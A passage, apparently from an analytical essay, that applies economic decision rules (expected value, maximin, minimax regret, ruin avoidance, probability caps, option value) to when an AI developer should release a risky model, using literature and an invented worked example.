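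Those percentages are easy to misuse because they compare adopting AI with never adopting it. A company that paces its development is choosing between adopting AI now and adopting it later, when most of the extra years of life would still be available. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply at that point. So a 29 percent threshold doesn't justify running a 29 percent risk this year if the risk would be 15 percent next year. Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), and announced a correction in August 2025. Because of an error, the original code had found only locally best solutions, and the new code found some cases in which a pause was optimal after all.

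### Paying to lower the risk

In a 2025 paper that Gan cites, Jones then asked how much society should spend on reducing the risk. His earlier figures suggest that the sum could be large. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about 100,000 dollars to each person, or two and a half years of an average American's consumption.

The calculation depends on both willingness to pay and whether the spending works. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

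In the invented case, suppose an emergency safety programme could halve the risk at once. The programme would be worth 1.01 trillion dollars compared with going ahead at 2 percent risk. But society can also halve the risk by waiting a year, so it should pay at most about 119 billion dollars for the programme, which is how much more the programme is worth than waiting.

### The people who die waiting

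About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares developing AI to operating on a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe.

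His simplest calculation assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it, because they would then keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, it would still lengthen the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for an average of 60, the limit would be about 33 percent.

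Like Jones's percentages, these compare launching with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r as safety research advances. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

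or no wait at all if this comes out negative.

The formula weighs two effects. Waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people who would have benefited from a successful launch die during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first effect is larger. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. About 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and since the launch would have succeeded four times out of five, waiting also lowers the average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 percentage points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

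The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover a wide range of cases, including these:

| Starting risk | Best wait if risk falls 10 percent a year | Best wait if risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | 6.8 months |
| 20 percent | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because most of the centuries they might gain are far away, while the danger of a bad launch is close. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best wait in the 20 percent case grows from eight months to 2.6 years. The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. The danger may also make people more impatient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic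 Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which higher existential risk raises discount rates, so people invest less in reducing that risk.

Bostrom also allows for each extra year of life being worth less than the last, but he assumes only a mild decline. His exponent is 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, this implies that a person should accept a 40 percent chance of dying today in return for doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom observes that few people would take that bet at 50 percent, and I suspect most would refuse it at 40 as well. A larger exponent would lengthen the waits.

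### When a short pause pays

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before a dangerous model exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once one exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after a company builds the model, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the model is five years away and the risk of catastrophe falls by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent or less after that. The best pause between building the model and launching it is 3.6 months if the risk started at 5 percent, 9.4 months if it started at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it started at 50 percent. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor,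 slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the model quickly and then pause before launching it.

This advice assumes that nobody steals the finished model's weights during the pause. If theft is likely, part of the pause should come before training, as Anthropic's did, even though researchers learn less in those months.

A pause can also fail in ways that the formula leaves out. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so capability could jump when it ends, without the world having had any practice with models of intermediate capability. For these and other reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

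How long the invented developer should wait depends heavily on what its step would deliver. Its risk is 2 percent and halves in a year. With those figures, the developer should launch immediately under Bostrom's formula, but wait up to four years under the dollar calculation. Delaying the developer's step by a year means losing benefits equivalent to at most 12,000 lives. If superintelligence could end nearly all deaths at once, a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths, roughly 5,000 times as many.

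The next model from a frontier developer will probably be more like the invented step. Bostrom himself doubts that models just short of general intelligence would quickly lower the death rate, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients worldwide. A developer that cites the daily death toll as a reason to release its next model this spring needs to show that the model would soon prevent a good part of those deaths.

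### Whether future generations count

Bostrom's analysis counts only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is right overall.

People who die of old age during a delay are a loss whether or not we count future people, but humanity survives their deaths. If we count future people, who vastly outnumber those who die waiting, the serious harm from delay is the chance that humanity destroys itself in some other way before it gets the benefits. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the risk of launching superintelligence.

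Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity, a figure invented for illustration. Waiting 29 years would then give humanity its best chance of survival, while the best wait for people now alive would be eight months. Even for humanity, a longer wait is not always better. If other dangers carried a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the best wait would drop to 14 years, and humanity should then accept a 4.5 percent risk at launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

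Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its person-affecting view, which counts only the people alive now. One wrote that existing people care about their children and humanity's future, so even this view has to give the future some weight. The same critic argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived their attempts. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth knowing. Another commenter defended the view as closer to how people behave. Birth rates are falling across the world, and in a study by Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the plainest terms did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad.

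Others object to the conclusion more than to the method. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably slow down a good deal as it approached very powerful AI, despite the cost to people now alive. He argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, someone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those cases.

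Giving more weight to the future can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption on offer, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 30 to 91 percent if AI lengthens lives, but cuts it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't. The risk rises in the first case because Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. If people live twice as long and the number of births stays the same, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a planner who only wants the largest total would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to get there. That result assumes that medicine would never lengthen lives as much without AI. Readers who don't think that a bigger population makes up for a risk of extinction can reject the result and still accept the rest of the model.

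Both the economists' and the philosophers' calculations also equate a chance of extinction with the death of a proportionate share of the population. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same danger either way. Bostrom likewise lets his probability of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Many people see a moral difference between the two cases. Extinction is worse in that it also ends the future, but most people would consider it a crime to go ahead with a launch that was certain to kill a tenth of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

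### When speed lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a different reason for speed that has force even for people who care only about humanity's long-term survival. Their argument starts from state hazard. If the world is already in danger and further progress would make it safe, moving faster reduces the time it spends exposed to that danger.

In a 2020 version of the argument, which Bostrom summarises, Aschenbrenner describes a "time of perils" in which humanity is advanced enough to build weapons that could end it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Growth eventually ends that period because richer people value their lives more relative to further consumption, just as v(c) rises in Jones's model, so they spend more on protection. Faster growth may therefore raise the danger in the near term but still improve humanity's odds of survival in the long run.

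Whether a faster pace lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on the relative size of the state hazard, which builds up over time, and the step hazard, which comes from each advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world needs 60 years at its present pace to reach safety, with a state hazard of 0.5 percent a year and a step hazard that adds up to 0.1 over the whole period. The total hazard is 0.4, so the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. At twice the pace, the world reaches safety in 30 years and the chance falls to 22 percent. If doubling the pace also doubled the step hazard, because developers had less time to understand each advance, the chance would be 30 percent, still slightly lower than at the present pace. But if the state hazard were only 0.1 percent a year, doubling both the pace and the step hazard would raise the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 21 percent.

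The argument therefore holds only if existing technology already poses a fairly high danger, rushing advances does not make them much riskier, and the extra wealth goes into protection. An AI developer that could never pay for the harm it causes has little reason of its own to spend more on safety as it grows richer. If most of the danger comes from AI models not yet built, moving faster mainly makes that danger arrive sooner.

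### The missing probability

Every calculation in this section needs a probability of catastrophe, which no method of weighing outcomes can supply. Published figures vary widely. Gan uses a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control during the 18 months of fastest progress if nobody slows down, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, consider disaster almost certain. Jones's invented rates of 1 and 2 percent a year would compound to about 10 and 18 percent over a decade. Bostrom doesn't choose a figure, and tabulates probabilities from 1 to 99 percent.

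These figures come from individual judgments and from assumptions needed to run a model, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers as a group believe. They also describe different events over different periods. A developer needs to know how likely its next AI model is to kill 10 million people, and a forecast of the probability of extinction this century does not provide that.

A rough conversion shows that the disagreement over total risk changes what the developer should do. Suppose the road to superintelligence consists of ten equally dangerous steps, and every catastrophe is like the one in the example. If the total risk is 1 percent, each step carries a risk of about 0.1 percent, and the developer should go ahead now. If the total is 10 percent, each step carries about 1 percent, and the developer should wait a year. If the total is 75 percent, each step carries about 13 percent,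 and the developer should refuse, because the risk would still be far too high after a year's wait.

Averaging the three opinions with equal weights gives a risk of 4.7 percent a step, which is too high even after a year's wait. Nearly all of that figure comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If that expert gets a weight of only one tenth and the other two share the rest equally, the average drops to 1.8 percent and waiting a year becomes the best choice. The decision therefore depends largely on who chooses the experts and their weights, which is one reason to look for rules that do not need a single agreed probability.

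## Rules for risks whose odds or size cannot be pinned down

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where nobody can state them with confidence. John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight both insisted on the distinction in 1921. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Keynes on matters for which "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The danger from an AI model that has not yet been trained is largely uncertain in this sense, and its size is uncertain too. The hypothetical catastrophe kills 10 million people, but a real one could kill far fewer, or everyone.

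Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for risks whose odds or size cannot be estimated precisely. These rules require less information than an expected-value calculation, and most are more cautious.

### Losses with a thick tail

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman kept the expected-value method and asked what happens to it when the odds themselves are uncertain. His answer is the "dismal theorem", which he derives in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

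Suppose the growth of consumption between now and the future, y, follows a bell curve. If we know how wide the curve is, disasters far from the centre are so rare that they add little to the average. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has thicker tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, roughly |y|^−(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k measures the strength of prior knowledge.

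An extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, in proportion to e^(−γy), where γ is the same exponent as in Jones's model. As y falls towards minus infinity, this exponential grows faster than any power of |y| can shrink, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite n makes it thin enough for the expected value to be finite.

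Weitzman then removes the infinity by assuming a level of consumption below which people die. He sets that level using λ, the value of civilisation per person as a multiple of yearly consumption. With γ = 2 and λ = 1,000, people should give up about 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of the end of life. With λ = 100, which is closer to ordinary estimates of the value of one person's life, the figure is 33 percent. The answer therefore depends on λ, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

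The theorem does not apply to the invented developer as described, because its loss is fixed at 100 trillion dollars. Suppose instead that every catastrophe costs at least 10 trillion, one in ten catastrophes costs more than 100 trillion, one in a hundred costs more than 1,000 trillion, and so on. Without a ceiling on the loss, the average is infinite, and the developer should refuse the step however long it waits, unless waiting removes the danger entirely. With a ceiling of 80,000 trillion, the value of everyone now alive, the average loss is 99.9 trillion, and taking the step after a year's wait is still barely worthwhile. With a ceiling ten times higher, the average is 123 trillion, and the developer should refuse even after waiting a year.

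The Yale economist William Nordhaus objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs special assumptions, which do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. In the simplified version in his *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the probability of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to c^k. The expected value of an extra dollar is then infinite only if γ is at least k + 1, so a thick tail is not enough by itself. He estimated k at between about 2.3 and 4.5, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. At k = 3, γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than most economists find plausible.

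That record is weak evidence about AI. Its worst falls came mostly from wars and commodity prices, and data on surviving countries cannot include the catastrophe that AI researchers fear. Nordhaus himself lists "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify paying attention to tail risks.

Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that the infinity was never the main point. Cutting off the tail removes it, but the result then depends on where the tail is cut. The invented figures support his argument, since the developer's choice changes with a ceiling that has nothing to do with its AI model.

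Nordhaus's better objection is that a policy decision depends on the difference an action makes, while the theorem describes only how bad the future might be. If asteroids threaten an infinite expected loss but nobody can deflect the worst of them, that infinite loss has no bearing on what to do. A developer likewise needs to know how much danger its own increase in capability adds.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

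Maximin is the simplest rule that needs no probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The invented developer could lose 100 trillion dollars if it takes the step now or after waiting a year, and would lose nothing if it never takes the step. Under maximin, it should therefore never take the step, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

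Maximin is one way to make the precautionary principle precise. The principle's best-known official version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. It says states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't specify which measure to take.

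The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend maximin by limiting when it applies. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) adopts three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which excludes science-fiction scenarios.

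The developer's step meets most of these conditions but probably not the second. If a life is valued at $10 million, a gain of $1.2 trillion is worth as much as saving 120,000 people, and few would call that a small thing to give up. Gardiner's principle fits better if AI would mainly make rich people richer than if it would cure diseases, because in Jones's model with γ = 2, even infinite wealth adds only a sixth to a person's present well-being.

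Gardiner's limits also require someone to decide which outcomes are realistic, and no principle settles that decision. Excluding a one-in-a-billion catastrophe itself requires a rough judgment of probability. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. By contrast, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* defends the idea of a coherent rule against a formal argument that none exists.

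In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Inaction also creates risks, so the strong form would forbid every option, including doing nothing. But in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends special precautions against the worst case when the harm would be catastrophic. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. In *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin appealing where a harm may be extremely bad and science cannot assign it a probability.

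Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most cases, because it is likely to make people worse off. It becomes attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. But under those conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the same precaution. For the invented developer, the two methods agree only in part. At a 2 percent risk, both rule out going now, but maximin also rules out the option of waiting a year, which has a small positive expected value. The case for maximin therefore depends on how much the developer distrusts the 2 percent estimate.

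### The worst case within a range of odds

A developer that distrusts a single probability may still be willing to give a range. It can then work out each option's expected value at every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard mathematical form in 1989.

Suppose the risk of going now is between 0.1 and 5 percent, and a year's wait halves it wherever in the range it lies. The values in trillions of dollars are:

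| | Risk of 0.1 percent | Risk of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 1.10 | −3.86 |
| Wait a year | 1.03 | −1.45 |
| Never take the step | 0 | 0 |

The developer should refuse, because only refusal avoids an expected loss at the top of the range. Unlike with maximin, evidence can change the decision under this rule. If testing brought the top of the range below 2.14 percent, the developer would wait a year and then go ahead.

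The drawback of this rule is that the most alarming estimate in the range determines the decision. One expert who says 13 percent outweighs any number who say 0.1 percent, and a company that dislikes the result can leave that expert out. A common remedy is to give some weight to each end of the range. If the developer puts between 3 and 42 percent of the weight on the worst case and the rest on the best case, it should wait a year. It should refuse only if it puts more than 42 percent on the worst case. Waiting is therefore reasonable for people with different degrees of pessimism, though choosing a weight is as arbitrary as choosing a probability.

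### Regret in both directions

Maximin leaves out the gains lost by refusing a risk. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes them into account. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result the decision-maker could have had by knowing the truth in advance. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

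If the developer can only take the step or refuse it, it compares the regret from two mistakes. Refusing a safe step costs 1.2 trillion dollars in regret and taking a dangerous one costs 100 trillion, so the developer should refuse. If it can also wait a year, there are three possibilities: the step is already safe, it is dangerous but the extra year makes it safe, or it is dangerous and remains so after the year.

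| Regret in trillions of dollars | Safe now | Safe only after a year | Dangerous either way | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 0 | 101.08 | 100 | 101.08 |
| Wait a year | 0.12 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Never take the step | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.2 |

Refusing is still the best choice by a wide margin, so in this form the rule is about as strict as maximin. It's much less strict if the developer measures regret in expected values over the range of 0.1 to 5 percent. The largest regret is then 3.86 trillion for going now, 1.45 trillion for waiting and 1.10 trillion for refusing. Waiting becomes the best choice once the top of the range falls below 4.3 percent, about twice the level at which the worst-case rule allows waiting.

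*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a laboratory that must fix its division of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. The paper considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether safety work also speeds up capability. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. Within those limits, the regulator picks the fixed division that minimizes the largest increase in the probability of catastrophe, across the 13 possibilities, over what a regulator who knew the truth would achieve.

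Ignorance does little harm in ten of the 13 cases, where the fixed division comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best informed choice among the divisions Gan tested. In the other three, safety work also advances capability, and the worst regret in his main scenario is 5.9 points. Finding out whether safety work has this side effect would eliminate that regret, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. A developer with limited time for measurement might therefore measure the side effect first.

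An option with low regret can still be dangerous. In one of Gan's cases, where danger continues after the period of fastest progress, the chosen division leaves a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe. Its regret is tiny because every division the regulator could afford was about as bad. Minimax regret compares only the options listed, so the list has to include slower and more expensive ones. The invented developer's list includes refusal, so taking a dangerous step has a regret of 100 trillion dollars.

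### Avoiding ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that judging each step separately is a mistake when the worst outcome allows no recovery, because small risks add up over many steps. A gambler who risks everything on each bet will eventually lose it all, however good the odds. If the developer takes twenty steps with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each, its chance of causing at least one catastrophe is 33 percent. If it waits a year before each step and that halves each risk, the chance is still 18 percent.

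Taleb and his co-authors apply precaution only to harm that could spread worldwide and be permanent. They say that whoever proposes an activity that could cause such harm must show that it is almost certainly safe. The developer can't show that when the risk is 2 percent or 1 percent, so under their rule it should not proceed.

A developer can keep increasing capability and still limit the long-run chance of catastrophe if the risk of each step shrinks fast enough for the sum to stay small. For example, if the first step carries a 2 percent risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance of catastrophe stays below 4 percent however many steps the developer takes. This gives safety research a clearer target than "be careful", although a stronger AI model may well be more dangerous than the last.

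Critics can fairly ask who decides which activities threaten ruin. Taleb and his co-authors included genetically modified crops. Weitzman, who took catastrophic risks seriously, thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and only the fittest have survived natural selection. AI has no comparable record, so the case for precaution is stronger for AI than it was for crops. But the invented catastrophe is not ruin in the strict sense, since humanity would survive it and could learn from it. The argument applies in full to extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

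### A cap on the probability

Under the last rule, the developer seeks the largest gains it can without exceeding a cap on the probability of catastrophe, which must be chosen separately. If the cap is 1 percent, the hypothetical developer should wait a year, which would lower its risk to exactly 1 percent. If the cap is 2 percent, it may take the step now. If the cap is 0.5 percent, it must find another way to reduce the risk further or give up the step.

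A cap on the probability of catastrophe has an advantage when the size of the loss is unclear. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars or 10,000 trillion, so the rule still works when the distribution of losses has a thick tail. The developer also doesn't need to know the exact probability, only that it is below the cap.

That simplicity creates problems. A cap treats 10 million deaths and the end of humanity as equally bad unless each has its own limit. Risk below the cap doesn't count against a developer, so one at 0.5 percent could accept another 0.4 percent for a trivial profit. Charging developers for the risk that remains under the cap would discourage this. A company can also split a forbidden 2 percent step into two permitted steps of about 1 percent each, which a limit on total risk over a period would prevent.

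The developer also has to decide which estimate the cap applies to. If estimates range from 0.1 to 5 percent, a cautious developer would apply the cap to the highest. A year's wait would then leave a risk of 2.5 percent, still well above a 1 percent cap.

### When delay can also end in catastrophe

If a developer holds back, a less careful company may take the lead and cause the same catastrophe, yet most of these rules treat holding back as safe. A rule that forbids any option that could lead to catastrophe would therefore forbid every option, including holding back. This is a sharper version of Sunstein's objection to strong precaution.

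Suppose that if the invented developer holds back, there is a chance q that a rival takes the same step now at a 4 percent risk, and that going now would prevent this. With the catastrophe valued at 100 trillion dollars as before, waiting a year is better than going now if q is below 31 percent. Above that, the risk from the rival outweighs the benefit of the developer's extra care. Refusing for good is worse than waiting at any given q, and it probably raises q.

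This objection is most damaging to maximin, which can't choose between the three options because they now all have the same worst outcome. The dismal theorem can't choose either, because the expected loss is infinite on each side. The developer has to compare how likely each danger is. The other rules can do that if the developer applies them to the risk to the world, not only to the risk from its own model. For instance, a 1 percent cap would then rule out refusal whenever q is above 25 percent.

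The best reply is to hold both dangers to the same standard of evidence. We can always imagine a precaution leading to disaster, just as we can with a new model. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic should therefore also apply to the danger from the reckless rival. A company has an interest in believing that its competitors are less careful, so it should say which rival it means, how close that rival is, and why it expects the rival's step to be more dangerous.

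Tan reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about races. In his model, a catastrophe harms every competitor equally, whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to wait. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters nobody. But this holds only if a competitor faces the same chance of ruin whatever it does. In the invented case, the developer's choice changes that chance, so the size of the loss still matters.

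### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Another defect of rules that give enormous losses unlimited weight is that arbitrarily small probabilities can control the decision. Nordhaus describes an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If the harm of zero consumption is infinite, people should pay that amount even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to abandon any product for which someone can describe a conceivable path to extinction.

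Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that this is hard to avoid. They imagine someone who is certain to live one more year and can swap that for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks good. But after 10,000 swaps, the person has about one chance in 22,000 of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once.

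"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. It may be timid, allowing people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The same reasoning applies to losses if each catastrophe in a chain is ten times worse and only slightly less likely than the one before.

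A cap on the probability of catastrophe is timid in this sense. At a limit of 1 percent, the developer must turn down a cure for every disease if it would raise the risk from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. Maximizing expected value without a ceiling on losses is reckless. A developer choosing a rule must therefore accept one of these faults, and timidity seems the lesser one for a company that risks other people's lives.

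A ceiling on losses limits how much tiny probabilities can affect the decision. If no catastrophe can cost more than $80,000 trillion, a one in 67,000 chance of the worst outcome cancels the whole gain of $1.2 trillion. A one in 67 million chance cancels only a thousandth of the gain, so the developer can reasonably ignore it. Weitzman would object that any such ceiling is arbitrary, and people who count future generations would set it much higher.

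None of this is a reason to dismiss a risk of 2 percent, or even 0.1 percent. The paradox concerns probabilities so small that no evidence could support them. If a developer's own staff put the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand, ordinary expected value already gives the danger substantial weight.

### Where the rules agree

The table compares the rules in the original case, without the reckless rival. The third column allows only the three original choices of going now, waiting a year or refusing. The last column allows longer waits and assumes that each further year halves the remaining risk and reduces the remaining gains by a tenth. The thick-tail and cap rows use the 2 percent estimate, and the ruin row also starts each step at 2 percent.

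| Rule | What the developer needs to know | With a wait of one year at most | With longer waits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a thick tail | The probability, the shape of the tail and a ceiling on losses | Wait if the ceiling is 80,000 trillion dollars, refuse if it is ten times that | Wait four years with either ceiling |
| Maximin | Which outcomes are realistic | Refuse | Refuse |
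| Worst case over a range of 0.1 to 5 percent | The range, and the gains and losses | Refuse | Wait six years |
| Minimax regret over the same range | The range, and the gains and losses | Refuse | Wait three years |
| Avoiding ruin, with at most a 5 percent total risk over twenty steps | The risk of each step and the number of steps | Refuse | Wait three years before each step |
| A cap of 1 percent | Whether the risk is below the cap | Wait a year | Wait a year |

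With these settings, no rule allows the developer to take the step now. If only a short wait is possible, most rules lead to refusal. If longer waits are possible, every rule except maximin favours waiting and then taking the step, but the rules differ on how long to wait, from one year to six. The ceiling on losses, which changed the decision before, no longer affects it. Waiting three years before each of twenty steps would take 60 years, however, so the ruin rule is still very demanding unless one year's research makes several later steps safer.

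This agreement depends on the delay being useful. If research halved the risk in the first year and achieved nothing afterwards, the worst-case, regret and ruin rules would all again lead to refusal, and only the cap would clearly favour waiting a year.

With a reliable test at the end of the year, even maximin would accept waiting. The developer could refuse after a bad result, so waiting could turn out no worse than refusing now, and it would keep the chance of a gain. The largest regret from waiting would fall from 100 trillion dollars to 0.12 trillion. But maximin would require the test to be perfect. A test that missed one dangerous step in twenty would reduce a 2 percent risk to about 0.1 percent, which is low enough for a 1 percent cap but not for maximin.

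## Learning before committing

So far, waiting has helped the hypothetical developer mainly because a year of work made its next step less dangerous. Waiting can help even if the danger stays the same, because the developer may learn during the year whether its planned model is dangerous.

### What a year of study is worth

Suppose the step carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and nothing done during the year lowers it. The developer spends the year studying the planned model. Such a study flags 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

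| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 1.6 percent | 0.4 percent | 2 percent |
| Safe model | 9.8 percent | 88.2 percent | 98 percent |
| Chance of catastrophe after this result | 14 percent | 0.45 percent | |

A flag raises the probability of catastrophe from 2 to 14 percent (1.6 out of 11.4). If there is no flag, the probability falls to 0.45 percent (0.4 out of 88.6). The delay cuts the total gains to 1.08 trillion dollars, so society's break-even risk is now 1.07 percent. The developer should therefore refuse a flagged model and proceed with an unflagged one. In trillions of dollars, that plan is worth

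0.882 × 1.08 − 0.004 × 100 = 0.55.

Taking the step now is worth −0.82 trillion, and never taking it is worth zero. The gain from waiting comes entirely from the study, because the planned model is as dangerous as it was a year earlier. This gain is eight times the 0.069 trillion that the developer got from a year in which the risk halved but it learned nothing about its own model.

About six in seven flags would be false alarms, costing society roughly $100 billion in lost gains. The study is still worthwhile because it would avoid four-fifths of an expected loss of $2 trillion.

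With these error rates, studying first is the best choice if the initial risk is between 0.28 and 4.6 percent. Above that range, a model is too dangerous even if the study doesn't flag it. Below that range, the loss from delay outweighs the value of the knowledge. Below about 0.13 percent, the developer should go ahead even after a flag, so the study could not change the decision.

A developer that counts only its own gains and losses has no reason to wait for the study, because no result would stop it. After a year's delay its break-even risk is 15.3 percent, so it would go ahead even with a flagged model whose risk is 14 percent. The study protects outsiders only if someone makes the developer act on the results.

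### Option value

Two 1974 papers about land worked out the general principle. In one of them, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a natural area that its owner could develop now or later but could never restore. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods. Developing the land at once brings a benefit B in the first period. In the second period, developed land brings either a gain G or, with probability p, a loss L, and by then the owner knows which.

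Developing now is worth B + (1 − p)G − pL. Waiting is worth (1 − p)G, because the owner then develops only if the news is good. Waiting is therefore better when the expected loss it avoids, pL, exceeds the benefit it gives up, B.

For example, let B be 1, G be 10, L be 20 and p be 20 percent. Developing now is worth 1 + 8 − 4 = 5, while waiting is worth 8. An owner who forgot that the news was coming would value waiting at 8 − 4 = 4, and so would develop the land now. The difference between 8 and 4 is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known. (Environmental economists usually say "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion.) Arrow and Fisher proposed treating option value as a charge on immediate development, which would reduce the value of developing now from 5 to 1.

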